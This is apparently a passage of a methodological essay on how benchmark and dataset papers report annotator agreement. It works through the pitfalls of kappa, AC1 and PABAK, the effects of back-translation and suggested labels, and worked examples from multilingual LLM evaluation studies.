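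An average at least gives every language the same weight. Pooling all the labels to calculate one kappa can give a high value even when none of the parts has a high kappa on its own. Suppose annotators label two datasets of equal size without looking at the items, answering "yes" at random 98% of the time in dataset A and 2% of the time in dataset B.

| Invented data | Share of "yes" | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
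|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 98% | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0 |
| Dataset B | 2% | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0 |
| A and B pooled | 50% | 0.961 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

Observed agreement is the same in all three rows. But "yes" and "no" are equally common in the pooled data, so the formula sets expected agreement at 0.5, which assumes that annotators answering at random would say "yes" half the time in both datasets. The kappa of 0.92 shows only that the annotators behaved differently in A and B, not that they can tell a "yes" item from a "no" item within either dataset.

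The general relation is

κ_pooled = 1 − Σ_g w_g(1 − κ_g)(1 − P_e,g)/(1 − P_e),

where w_g is the share of items in group g, P_e,g is the expected agreement within that group, and P_e is the expected agreement for the pooled labels. If the groups have the same label shares, the pooled kappa is just the average of the separate kappas, weighted by the number of items. The more the label shares differ, the further P_e falls below the average of the separate values, and the more pooling raises kappa.

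Pooling all 1,500 judgments in the study by Thellmann and colleagues would give a kappa of about 0.73, compared with a simple average of 0.60 for the five languages. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would not know that agreement was much lower in Norwegian and Danish.

The Swedish kappa is itself pooled across two collections of questions. A language model labelled 14% of the questions in the exam collection as culturally sensitive, and 98% of those in the collection of facts about Sweden. If the sample contained 50 questions from each collection, with these shares, annotators who labelled at random at those two rates would have a kappa of 0 on each collection but about 0.71 on the whole sample, not far below the actual 0.77. The Swedish annotators were professionals and almost certainly read the questions, but the kappa is weaker evidence of this than it appears. A separate kappa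 for each collection would be more informative.

Honda and Ohyama's method for combining groups avoids the problem. They first test whether agreement could be equal across the groups. If so, they estimate one common coefficient but allow label shares to differ between groups. With this kind of estimate, the difference in label shares between datasets A and B would not count as agreement about individual items.

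### A kappa of 0.99 beside a 99% correctness rate

Figures in the same table do not always describe the same judgments. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) examines the political leanings of language models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. One of its tables gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99 and, further down, a language correctness rate of 99%.

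If the 99% of labels marked "correct" and the kappa of 0.99 described the same yes-or-no judgments, the annotators would have had to agree almost every time. With 99% of the labels "correct", expected agreement is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.0198. A kappa of 0.99 requires 99% of that 0.0198, so observed agreement would have to be about 0.9998.

The kappa is for translations of 62 statements from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. Three native speakers of each language checked the translations, 310 in total. If 99% of their labels had been "correct", one two-to-one split among the 310 translations would have reduced kappa to about 0.89.

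The 99% actually refers to a sample of 2,200 news headlines written by language models, for which the appendix gives a separate kappa of about 0.98. If three people judged every headline and 99% of their labels were "correct", that kappa would mean they disagreed on only one or two of the 2,200. This is possible, but it would be remarkable for judgments about grammar and meaning. The main text, however, calls agreement on the headlines moderate and describes the kappas as agreement between models and people, so it is unclear whose agreement the 0.98 measures.

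Even the 0.99 for the translations cannot be the kappa for one set of yes-or-no judgments in one language. With 62 statements and three annotators, a single disagreement on one statement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.978 or less. The figure must combine several languages, the separate judgments on grammar and meaning, or both. The paper also lists the lack of inter-annotator agreement as a limitation of its translation procedure, which is hard to reconcile with reporting a kappa for the translations.

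### Where "almost perfect" comes from

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as Honda and Ohyama note, but recommended them as a useful guide. They did not base the boundaries on how much error a dataset can tolerate. Suppose three annotators answer 100 four-option questions and use the options equally often. If they split two to one on 21 questions and agree on the rest, kappa is 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement even though they disagreed on about one question in five.

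Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis and are stricter. He treated an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. According to Klie and colleagues, he later called 0.8 the absolute lower limit and said that 0.9 would be better. These numbers are conventions too, but they relate the coefficient to what a researcher wants to conclude. In Artstein and Poesio's experience, labels with values below 0.8 tended to be unreliable.

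The interpretation of the Swedish kappa of 0.77 depends heavily on the choice of scale. It is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. It is "excellent", the highest rating, on the scale that Banerjee and colleagues proposed in 1999, which gives that rating to everything above 0.75.

Verbal labels also hide uncertainty. The Lithuanian interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect", and the Danish one from "poor" to "moderate". *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* describes its agreement as "substantial" to "almost perfect", citing the kappa of 0.725 and raw agreement of 90.2%. That kappa is only "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, which does not apply to raw percentages.

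Klie and colleagues advise against using the Landis and Koch scale. They recommend choosing a target before annotation starts, for example from a pilot study with experts or from earlier work on a similar task. For a benchmark, a sensible target would also depend on how the scores will be used. A few unreliable labels in a hundred matter little if one model leads another by 20 points, but could matter a great deal if it leads by one.

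### How dataset papers report agreement

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, mostly from 2018 or later. People had written or labelled the data in 298 of them, and 52% of these papers reported some measure of agreement. Of those that did, about half gave the value without interpreting it. Another 27% described it in their own words, which sometimes did not fit the number; for example, some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Only 16% cited a published scale, and 5% compared their result with earlier studies.

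Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values, though the samples were often small enough to need them. Of 288 agreement values, 91 came from only part of the dataset, and half of those 91 were based on 200 items or fewer. They estimate that it takes about 500 items to measure a kappa of 0.8 to within ±0.05. In ten cases, they could not tell which coefficient a paper had used because it gave only a name such as "kappa" or "IAA" (inter-annotator agreement).

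Klie and colleagues expect their figures to be optimistic, because the survey covered only leading conferences and journals in language research and the datasets were more popular than average. But some teams may have done checks they did not report. One of the researchers classified all the papers alone, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own, which Klie and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

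James likewise asks researchers to report confidence intervals, label shares, missing data and the background of the annotators. Together with the problems in the tables above, these recommendations suggest that a reader needs the following facts beside each kappa:

- the exact question the annotators answered, the labels they could choose, and whether they saw a proposed answer;
- the number of items, how the researchers selected them, and which datasets they came from;
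- the number of annotators per item, their language background and training, and whether the same people judged every item;
- the name of the coefficient, its 95% interval, and how the researchers calculated both;
- how often the annotators used each label, and how many items they agreed on unanimously;
- how many items the researchers left out because of missing or uncertain labels;
- whether the labels date from before or after any discussion or review, and how the team settled disagreements;
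- separate results for each language and dataset, even if the paper also gives an overall figure.

Publishing every annotator's label for every item would let readers calculate most of this themselves. Where privacy or space prevents that, a few counts would still allow many of these calculations. With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, readers can calculate unanimity, the label shares, Fleiss' kappa and a bootstrap interval from the number of items that received three, two, one and no "yes" labels. For the Danish items, the published figures imply that 82 received three "sensitive" labels, 15 received two, one received one and two received none.

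## What happens when almost every item gets the same label

In the study by Thellmann and colleagues, the Danish annotators all agreed on 84 of 100 items. Their Fleiss' kappa was still only 0.25, because 277 of their 300 labels were "sensitive". Some researchers treat such a low value as a defect of the formula and replace kappa with another coefficient. Others think it correctly shows that annotators disagree about which items deserve the rare label. The dispute matters for benchmarks because people who check answer keys or translations usually approve nearly all of them.

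### From 84% unanimity to a kappa of 0.25

The other 16 Danish items split two to one, so observed agreement is

P̄ = (84 + 16/3)/100 = 0.893.

"Sensitive" made up 92.3% of the labels and "not sensitive" 7.7%, which gives

P_e = 0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858 and κ = (0.893 − 0.858)/(1 − 0.858) = 0.25.

If the two labels had been equally common, the same 16 splits would have given a kappa of 0.79.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern as a paradox in 1990, for two observers who each give a yes-or-no label. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when the observers say yes at different rates. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 items and each approves 80, Cohen's kappa is 0.375. If one approves 90 and the other 70, with the same agreement, it rises to 0.41, even though their standards now clearly differ. Fleiss' kappa is 0.375 in both cases because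 it pools the annotators' labels, which removes the second paradox but not the first.

### AC1 and PABAK on the same counts

Gwet's AC1 has the same structure as kappa but a different expected agreement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give the formula for any number of annotators and K categories:

P_e(AC1) = Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)/(K − 1).

For the Danish items this is 2 × 0.923 × 0.077 = 0.142, so AC1 = (0.893 − 0.142)/(1 − 0.142) = 0.88.

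Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain where the formula comes from. Gwet assumed that annotators are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the rest. When at least one of two annotators flips a coin, their labels match by luck half the time, so expected agreement is half the probability that at least one of them flips. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet estimated it from the label shares, as 4p(1 − p) when there are two labels with shares p and 1 − p. The estimate is 1 if the labels are equally common and close to 0 if one of them dominates. For the Danish items it is 0.28.

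PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets expected agreement at 0.5 however often the annotators used each label. With two labels it is the same as Bennett's S and equals 2P̄ − 1, so it contains no information beyond the raw agreement. The last column of the table gives each coefficient's expected value if three people labelled the items at random, using "sensitive" 92.3% of the time.

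| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Danish annotators | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.858 | 0.25 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| AC1 | 0.142 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The choice of coefficient can reverse a comparison between languages. Kappa is lower for Danish than for Norwegian (0.25 against 0.44), although the intervals overlap, while AC1 is much higher for Danish (0.88 against 0.60). But labels assigned at random in the Danish proportions would have an AC1 of 0.84, which is also above the Norwegian value, so the higher Danish AC1 is little evidence of how carefully the annotators read the questions.

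### The argument for correcting kappa

The best argument against kappa is that equally skilled annotators can get very different values. Suppose two annotators check 2,000 answer keys and each judges 95% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. They agree on 90.5% of the keys however many are wrong. If half the keys are wrong, kappa is 0.81. If only 100 are wrong, kappa falls to 0.45, while AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. Someone who wants to measure the annotators' skill might reasonably object that kappa fell when their skill hadn't changed.

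Gwet's explanation is that kappa greatly overestimates how much agreement is due to luck. The Danish annotators presumably chose "sensitive" because a question was about Danish history or government, and the label was common because such questions were common. The expected agreement of 0.858 is calculated as if they had guessed on every item, choosing each label at its overall rate. Under Gwet's model, expected agreement with two labels cannot exceed 0.5.

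Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate to use. In their example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. When they judged whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, favours AC1 on similar grounds, using diagnoses of personality disorders.

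Simulations also favour AC1 in some respects. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022, cited in Menzner and Leidner's 2026 paper *Multi-Label Agreement*) studied yes-or-no labels from several annotators. They found that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommended it for small samples with skewed labels. Gwet argued in 2008 that AC1 is also less biased, meaning its average is closer to the true value.

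### The argument that the low kappa is right

In the example of the 2,000 answer keys, an annotator's rejections are a much less trustworthy guide to which keys are wrong when few of them are. If 100 keys are wrong, each annotator rejects 95 of them but also rejects 95 of the 1,900 correct keys, so half of the rejections are mistakes. If 1,000 keys are wrong, only 50 of an annotator's 1,000 rejections are mistakes. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, but kappa is lower in the first because a larger share of their rejections are wrong.

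Agreement on a single label makes this visible. For label j, it is the probability that a second annotator gives an item label j if a first annotator did:

A_j = Σ_i n_ij(n_ij − 1) / ((n − 1) Σ_i n_ij).

The Danish annotators used "not sensitive" 23 times. All three used it on two items, two used it on one item, and only one used it on 15 items. This gives A = (2 × 6 + 1 × 2)/(2 × 23) = 14/46 = 0.30. For "sensitive", A is 0.94. If one Danish annotator called a question sensitive, we can be fairly confident that another would too, but if one called it not sensitive, another would probably disagree.

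With two labels, Fleiss' kappa can be calculated directly from the agreement on either one:

κ = (A_j − p_j)/(1 − p_j).

Here p_j is the label's share, which is also the agreement on that label expected by chance. For "not sensitive", (0.304 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077) = 0.25. The common label gives the same result, because its agreement of 0.94 is only slightly above the 0.92 expected by chance. So the Danish kappa is low because the annotators seldom agreed on the rare label, not because of a flaw in the formula.

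The trials in Zec and colleagues' example show the same thing. The evaluators used "community" only 10 times in 171 labels, and one of them never used it. These counts and the reported agreement imply that no trial got the label from all three evaluators and only one got it from two. The AC1 of 0.881 therefore poorly describes how well they could recognise a community trial. A low kappa is a useful warning that evaluators may be unable to distinguish the less common categories. For the type of trial design, kappa was 0.230 and AC1 was 0.781, and Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs.

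Vach and Gerke object to AC1 on more general grounds. With two labels, AC1 sets expected agreement to 2p(1 − p), which is the rate at which two annotators would *disagree* if they labelled independently. For a given level of observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more skewed, even though skewed labels make chance agreement more likely. In one of their examples, two observers each say "yes" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow, which still leaves them agreeing on 80% of the cases. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

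They also reject the claim about bias. Gwet measured both coefficients against a true value defined within the model behind AC1, so AC1 unsurprisingly came closer. AC1's lower variation between samples doesn't settle the matter either, because with the Danish label shares it would be about 0.82 even if no two annotators ever gave the rare label to the same item. A coefficient confined to such a narrow range will look stable. AC1's Danish interval runs from 0.81 to 0.93, compared with −0.05 to 0.51 for kappa, but both intervals are based on the same 23 rare labels.

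Vach and Gerke say that nobody should interpret AC1 on the Landis and Koch scale, which was made for kappa, because the two coefficients measure different things. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. The 2013 study of personality disorders used the scale this way. One pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so switching coefficients changed the label for their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale.

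### Two annotators who approve at random

In an invented example, two annotators check 1,000 items, and each approves 97% of them at random without reading them. On average, they would both approve 941 items, both reject one and disagree on 58. The table compares them with two other pairs whose annotators also reject 30 items each.

| Annotators | Rejected by both | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
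|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at random | 1 | 0.942 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Never reject the same item | 0 | 0.940 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Agree on 20 rejections | 20 | 0.980 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An AC1 of 0.94 would be "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, but these annotators gave no information about any item. Gwet's model fails here because it treats skewed labels as evidence that the annotators were certain. It estimates that at least one annotator was guessing on about 12% of the items, but both were guessing on every item.

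AC1 rises only from 0.94 to 0.98 when the annotators agree on 20 rejections. Few readers would guess from such a small difference that the higher score comes from annotators who find mostly the same faults and the lower one from annotators who aren't looking for any.

A kappa of 0 doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. If all 1,000 items were sound, two careful annotators might each reject a few for trivial reasons and also get a kappa near 0. Kappa can show that their rejections don't match, but not whether any of the items were flawed.

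Menzner and Leidner note that both AC1 and PABAK can be positive when annotators label independently at the same skewed rate. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report at least one other along with the raw agreement and the label shares. Choosing in advance would at least prevent a team from switching to AC1 because it disliked its kappa result.

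### Doctors who rejected different answers

Real annotators can come very close to the random case. For *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook, and general practitioners wrote the answers. Two other doctors then independently rated each of the 2,000 answers as adequate or inadequate, without knowing who had written it.

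| | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor accepts | 1,804 | 96 |
| First doctor rejects | 96 | 4 |

The first and second doctors each rejected 5% of the 2,000 answers. By chance, both would have rejected the same 0.05 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 5 answers, and they both rejected 4. Observed agreement was 0.904 and expected agreement was 0.905, so Cohen's kappa was −0.011, while PABAK was 0.808 and AC1 was 0.894. AC1 would still have been 0.89 if the two doctors had never rejected the same answer.

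Ahmed and colleagues write in their main text that kappa is uninformative with labels this skewed. They are more careful in their appendix, where they say they do not claim high chance-corrected agreement, because kappa cannot distinguish the doctors' agreement from chance. They also call their rule for keeping answers conservative, since they discarded every answer that either doctor rejected.

Kappa is informative here because 2,000 answers are enough to measure it precisely, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to 0.029. If 200 of the answers had been bad and each doctor had independently caught half of them, each would have rejected 100, as they did, but about 50 of those rejections would have overlapped. The actual overlap was 4, so the doctors were not finding parts of one shared set of bad answers.

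This weakens the case for the discarding rule. If rejections depend on the reader rather than the answer, another pair of doctors would have removed a mostly different set, and a third doctor with the same habits would reject about 90 of the 1,804 remaining answers. The doctors may have differed in strictness, which would also reduce the overlap, or the answers may have been so good that only debatable faults were left.

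Another part of the study gives some support to the second explanation. Two general practitioners rated language models' responses on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating only 62.5% of the time, but their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76. The responses ranged from correct to useless, so the doctors had large differences in quality to agree about. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, but doctors with this training can evidently agree on which answers are bad when many of them are bad.

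Ahmed and colleagues report a second skewed table, for questions that a language model had rewritten in standard Bangla or English. Two annotators checked 500 of them. Both judged 490 faithful, and each rejected five that the other accepted. Kappa was −0.010 and AC1 was 0.980. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) includes a similar scenario, in which all the agreement is on one label. Kappa was negative there too, and AC1 was close to the raw agreement.

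Kappa gives very little information about the rewritten questions. The annotators rejected five questions each, and if they had agreed on just one of those rejections, kappa would have been 0.19. The published 95% interval, from −0.016 to −0.004, is much too narrow to reflect this. Ahmed and colleagues sensibly base their conclusion on the counts instead. The two annotators agreed that 98% of the rewritten questions were faithful, and they never rejected the same question.

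### When imbalance is the explanation for a low kappa

In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) adapted three English test sets for Urdu speakers in Pakistan. Annotators first sorted the items into those that could be translated directly, those that needed local adaptation and those that were irrelevant in Pakistan. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.39 and 0.46. Hashmat and colleagues say these values may underestimate the true agreement, because more than 75% of the items were classed as directly translatable.

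That share is for all the items together, and it differs a great deal among the three sets. The last column of the table shows what kappa would be with the same raw agreement but three equally common labels.

| Test set | Translate directly | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Kappa with equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PakAlpaca | 92% | 0.907 | 0.453 | 0.86 |
| PakBeaverTails | 84% | 0.822 | 0.457 | 0.73 |
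| PakTruthfulQA | 66% | 0.685 | 0.393 | 0.53 |

Imbalance could account for much of the low kappa in PakAlpaca, but it is a weak explanation for PakTruthfulQA, which has the lowest kappa and the least imbalance. Even if its labels were equally common, PakTruthfulQA's kappa would be only about 0.53. A small pilot study had already found the most disagreement in this set, particularly over whether an item could be translated directly or was irrelevant. One question asked what currency a traveller to France and Denmark would need. Some annotators read it as a general question about exchanging money, others as a question about Western travel. This kind of disagreement comes from unclear categories, so using a different coefficient would not remove it.

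These calculations are approximate because Hashmat and colleagues give the final categories, not the annotators' individual labels. They also describe the raw agreement as majority agreement in one place and as the annotators' agreement rate in another. To check the explanation properly, a reader would need the share of each label before voting, the pairwise agreement P̄ and the number of annotators per item. It would also help to know whether kappa includes the disputed items that went to a second group of annotators.

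A reader would most need the agreement on each category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) recommends calculating a separate kappa for each category, since an overall value can hide a problem with one of them. In *Pak3H*, the category to check is "irrelevant", which contains only 22 of the 4,445 PakAlpaca items. Annotators could disagree about nearly all 22 without much effect on the overall value.

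### A table of AC2 values above 0.9

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered categories by giving partial credit for near-misses. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) used it to measure agreement on a collection of example instructions and responses in five European languages. The collection is for training models rather than testing them, but the table of agreement by dataset and language is like those in benchmark papers. Two annotators graded the same entries, usually 50 per dataset and language, from A to D. The researchers merged A and B into one positive category before calculating AC2, which they chose over Cohen's kappa because most grades were positive.

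AC2 is above 0.90 in 37 of the 40 combinations of dataset and language, and the lowest value is 0.87. The table below shows five of the combinations.

| Dataset and language | Positive grades | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| multi-dolly-15k, German | 100% | 1 |
| multi-dialogues, Italian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Multi-PersonaIF, Italian | 72% | 0.94 |
| Multi-PersonaIF, French | 80% | 0.88 |
| Multi-TableGPT, Spanish | 76% | 0.87 |

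In the five combinations with an AC2 of exactly 1, both annotators graded every entry as positive. Kappa would be undefined for these combinations, as with the Swahili templates in *AfriSyCo*, and an AC2 of 1 doesn't show that the annotators would have recognised a bad entry.

AC2 values just below 1 are not much better. With three categories and the weights Baiamonte and colleagues used, annotators get 75% credit for adjacent grades and none for opposite ones. Two people who graded at random, with 95% of their grades positive and the rest C, would reach an AC2 of about 0.97. If the rest were all D, it would be about 0.90. Random grading could therefore produce the AC2 of the Italian dialogues.

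The Italian grades for Multi-PersonaIF are much stronger evidence that the annotators could tell good entries from bad, even though their AC2 of 0.94 is below the German combination's perfect 1. Only 72% of the Italian grades were positive, and random grading at that rate would give an AC2 of at most about 0.83. The higher observed value means that the annotators mostly found the same bad entries.

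### When the task is to catch bad questions

Many benchmark checks aim to find a small number of faulty items. If 97% of the items are sound, annotators who approve everything will be right 97% of the time and miss every faulty one. Agreement on approvals cannot show whether the check worked, so agreement on rejections matters most. The next table gives the agreement on the rare label for four of the cases above.

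| Rare label | Share of labels | Agreement on it | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive (Thellmann and colleagues, Danish) | 7.7% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Community trial (Zec and colleagues) | 5.8% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Inadequate answer (Ahmed and colleagues) | 5.0% | 4% | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Unfaithful rewriting (Ahmed and colleagues) | 1.0% | 0% | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Agreement on the rare label falls from 30% to 0% from the top of the table to the bottom, while AC1 rises from 0.88 to 0.98. A team that relied on AC1 would therefore rate highest the check that gave the least evidence of finding faults.

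Low agreement on rejections also means that the number of rejected items depends heavily on the rule for combining labels. Among the Danish items, two count as not sensitive if all three annotators must agree, three if a majority is enough and 18 if one annotator is enough. The doctors' labels lead to 196 rejected answers if one rejection is enough and 4 if it is not. Discarding every item that anyone rejects is the cautious choice, but if rejections rarely match, each additional annotator will reject items that the others accepted.

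Agreement on a rare label is hard to measure, mainly because it takes a lot of data. If 3% of items are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain about three of them, which is too few for any coefficient to measure agreement well. A random sample would need almost 1,700 items to include 50 faulty ones. Teams that can't check that many should report how many items each annotator rejected and how many they rejected in common. These counts are more useful than a choice between a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.94.

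Agreement on approvals can still be useful evidence. Menzner and Leidner compare the situation to aircraft maintenance, where engineers should leave most boxes on a checklist of defects unticked. If two engineers each inspect a part and leave its box blank, their agreement is informative. The same is true when two annotators approve a translation, if each read it closely enough to have noticed an error.

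## When annotators do not judge independently

Agreement between annotators is evidence about an item only if they could have disagreed. If the second annotator copied the first, their two labels are no better evidence than one. Nothing except the item itself should therefore push their labels in the same direction.

Fleiss' kappa cannot detect a shared influence on annotators, because it corrects only for the agreement expected from how often each label is used. If three annotators agree because they used the same translation program or saw the same suggested answer, kappa rises just as it would if each had recognised the right answer independently.

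### Checking Russian without reading Russian

For *MPR-GUI*, the benchmark about reading phone screens, GPT-4o translated 2,156 English items into five languages. The same six people, one of the researchers and five volunteers, then marked every item in every language "compliant" or "non-compliant". None had certified proficiency in more than two of the five languages. For the other languages, they translated the text back into English with DeepL or Google Translate and compared it with the original.

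Six annotators form 15 pairs, but few pairs have two people who could read the language. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa recalculated from the published number of annotators who approved each item.

| Language | Proficient annotators | Pairs of proficient annotators | Published kappa | Recalculated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| French | 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
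| Russian | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Japanese | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Thai | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

*MPR-GUI* reports in its text that each language had at least two proficient annotators, but its table of roles lists one for Russian. The text also gives a kappa range of 0.15 to 0.22, which doesn't exactly match either column. About 94% of the labels were "compliant", so the researchers attribute the low kappa values to skewed labels and rely on AC1 instead. AC1 is above 0.85 in every language, but labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have an AC1 of 0.86 to 0.88.

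A translation program can hide an error from annotators who rely on it. Suppose GPT-4o translates the button label "Share" into Russian as *dolya*, which means a portion. The program translates *dolya* back as "share", so five annotators see nothing wrong. A Russian reader would notice at once that the button on the screen is labelled with the verb *podelit'sya*.

Annotators who use the same program tend to miss the same errors and to reject the same sound translations when the program garbles them. Both tendencies raise kappa. In a mixed group, however, program users and proficient readers are looking at different texts, which can lower kappa. The net effect on such a group is hard to predict, and the table shows no clear pattern.

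All six annotators approved 1,634 of the Russian items. This is good evidence that the English back-translations looked right, but much weaker evidence about the Russian, because only one of the six annotators had certified proficiency in it. On another 325 items, five annotators approved and one objected. If the objector was often the proficient reader, those objections may be the most valuable labels in the set, but the published counts don't show who objected. In the other four languages, it would help to report agreement separately for proficient readers and for annotators who relied on a translation program. In Russian, the team would need a second proficient reader before it could calculate agreement among proficient readers.

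Proficient annotators then settled every disagreement. According to the table of roles, one person decided all 520 disputed Russian items. This step may well have improved the translations, but no second Russian reader checked the decisions.

*MPR-GUI* includes another test of the translations, which has a similar weakness. GPT-4o translated 500 English questions into each language and back, and a small model then answered both English versions. It got 87.2% of the originals right and 86.0% of those translated through Russian. This small drop doesn't show that the translations are free of errors like *dolya*, which disappear when the question is translated back into English.

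### Suggested answers

Annotators often see a proposed label and only approve or change it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much people's choices shift towards such suggestions. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly 200 from New York about health and vaccination. Five people judged each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's labels as text, and some saw those labels already highlighted in the form.

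Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the majority labels using F1, a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked without help and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose about as much when annotators saw its labels instead.

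The annotators were still paying attention when they saw suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, and they took no less time. The themes were open to interpretation and the experiment had no independently correct answers, so it can't show whether the suggestions made the labels more accurate. Suggestions probably influence annotators less on a chemistry question that they can answer easily.

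*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), by contrast, offers weak evidence that seeing a model's labels had little influence on its annotators. Two annotators reviewed the model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 texts. The evidence is weak because the check used few texts and the paper gives no exact figure for the fall. The annotators had also already seen how the model labelled texts before they worked without its labels.

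Suggested answers can affect agreement and accuracy differently, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose annotators answer four-option questions correctly 80% of the time when they see no suggestion, and spread their mistakes evenly over the other options. They then see a suggested answer to each question, and 90% of the suggestions are right. On some questions they accept the suggestion without thinking, and on the rest they answer as if they had not seen it.

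| Suggestions accepted without thinking | Kappa | Correct labels | Correct labels where the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 0.70 | 85% | 40% |
| Nine in ten | 0.93 | 89% | 8% |

The labels become more accurate overall because the suggestions are more accurate than the annotators. A team that only wants good labels might reasonably accept this. But if the annotators' job is to find errors in the suggested answers, the check with a kappa of 0.93 is by far the worst of the three.

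### Native speakers who edited English labels

A suggestion can also come from another person. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how language models respond to false claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Two native speakers per language marked phrases in 200 lines of model responses as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation.

For the four languages other than English, a model translated the response into English, and the lead annotator labelled the translation. The native speakers saw these labels and the reasons for them, then marked the original text, adding, removing or changing labels as they saw fit. The two English annotators started without labels. The table uses Cohen's kappa to compare how well the two annotators agreed with each other and how well, on average, they agreed with a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

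| Language | Saw the lead annotator's labels | Between the two annotators | Between annotators and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | no | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | yes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | yes | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | yes | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | yes | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Yoruba has the highest agreement between people and the lowest agreement with the model. This could be because both Yoruba speakers stayed close to the lead annotator's labels, which the model did not see. It could also be because the two speakers were good at the task and the model was bad at Yoruba. The kappas alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

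On confirmations, the German annotators had a kappa of 0.69, about the same as the English pair's 0.71, while the other three pairs were between 0.87 and 0.90, so seeing the English labels did not always lead to high agreement. The German and Chinese annotators overrode the lead annotator more often than the others did. Both German speakers, for instance, rejected "praise" as a label for words that translate as "vivid" and "practical". The native speakers therefore used some of their own judgment, though the study doesn't report how often each pair left the English labels unchanged. The team could have measured the influence of these labels directly by having another pair of Yoruba speakers label the same lines without seeing the English labels.

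The researchers shared labels because most disagreements in practice rounds arose when one annotator overlooked a phrase that both accepted once they saw it. A shared starting point reduces such oversights. However, if the lead annotator misses a phrase, two people who rely on the same list are more likely to miss it too.

### Dropping disputed items

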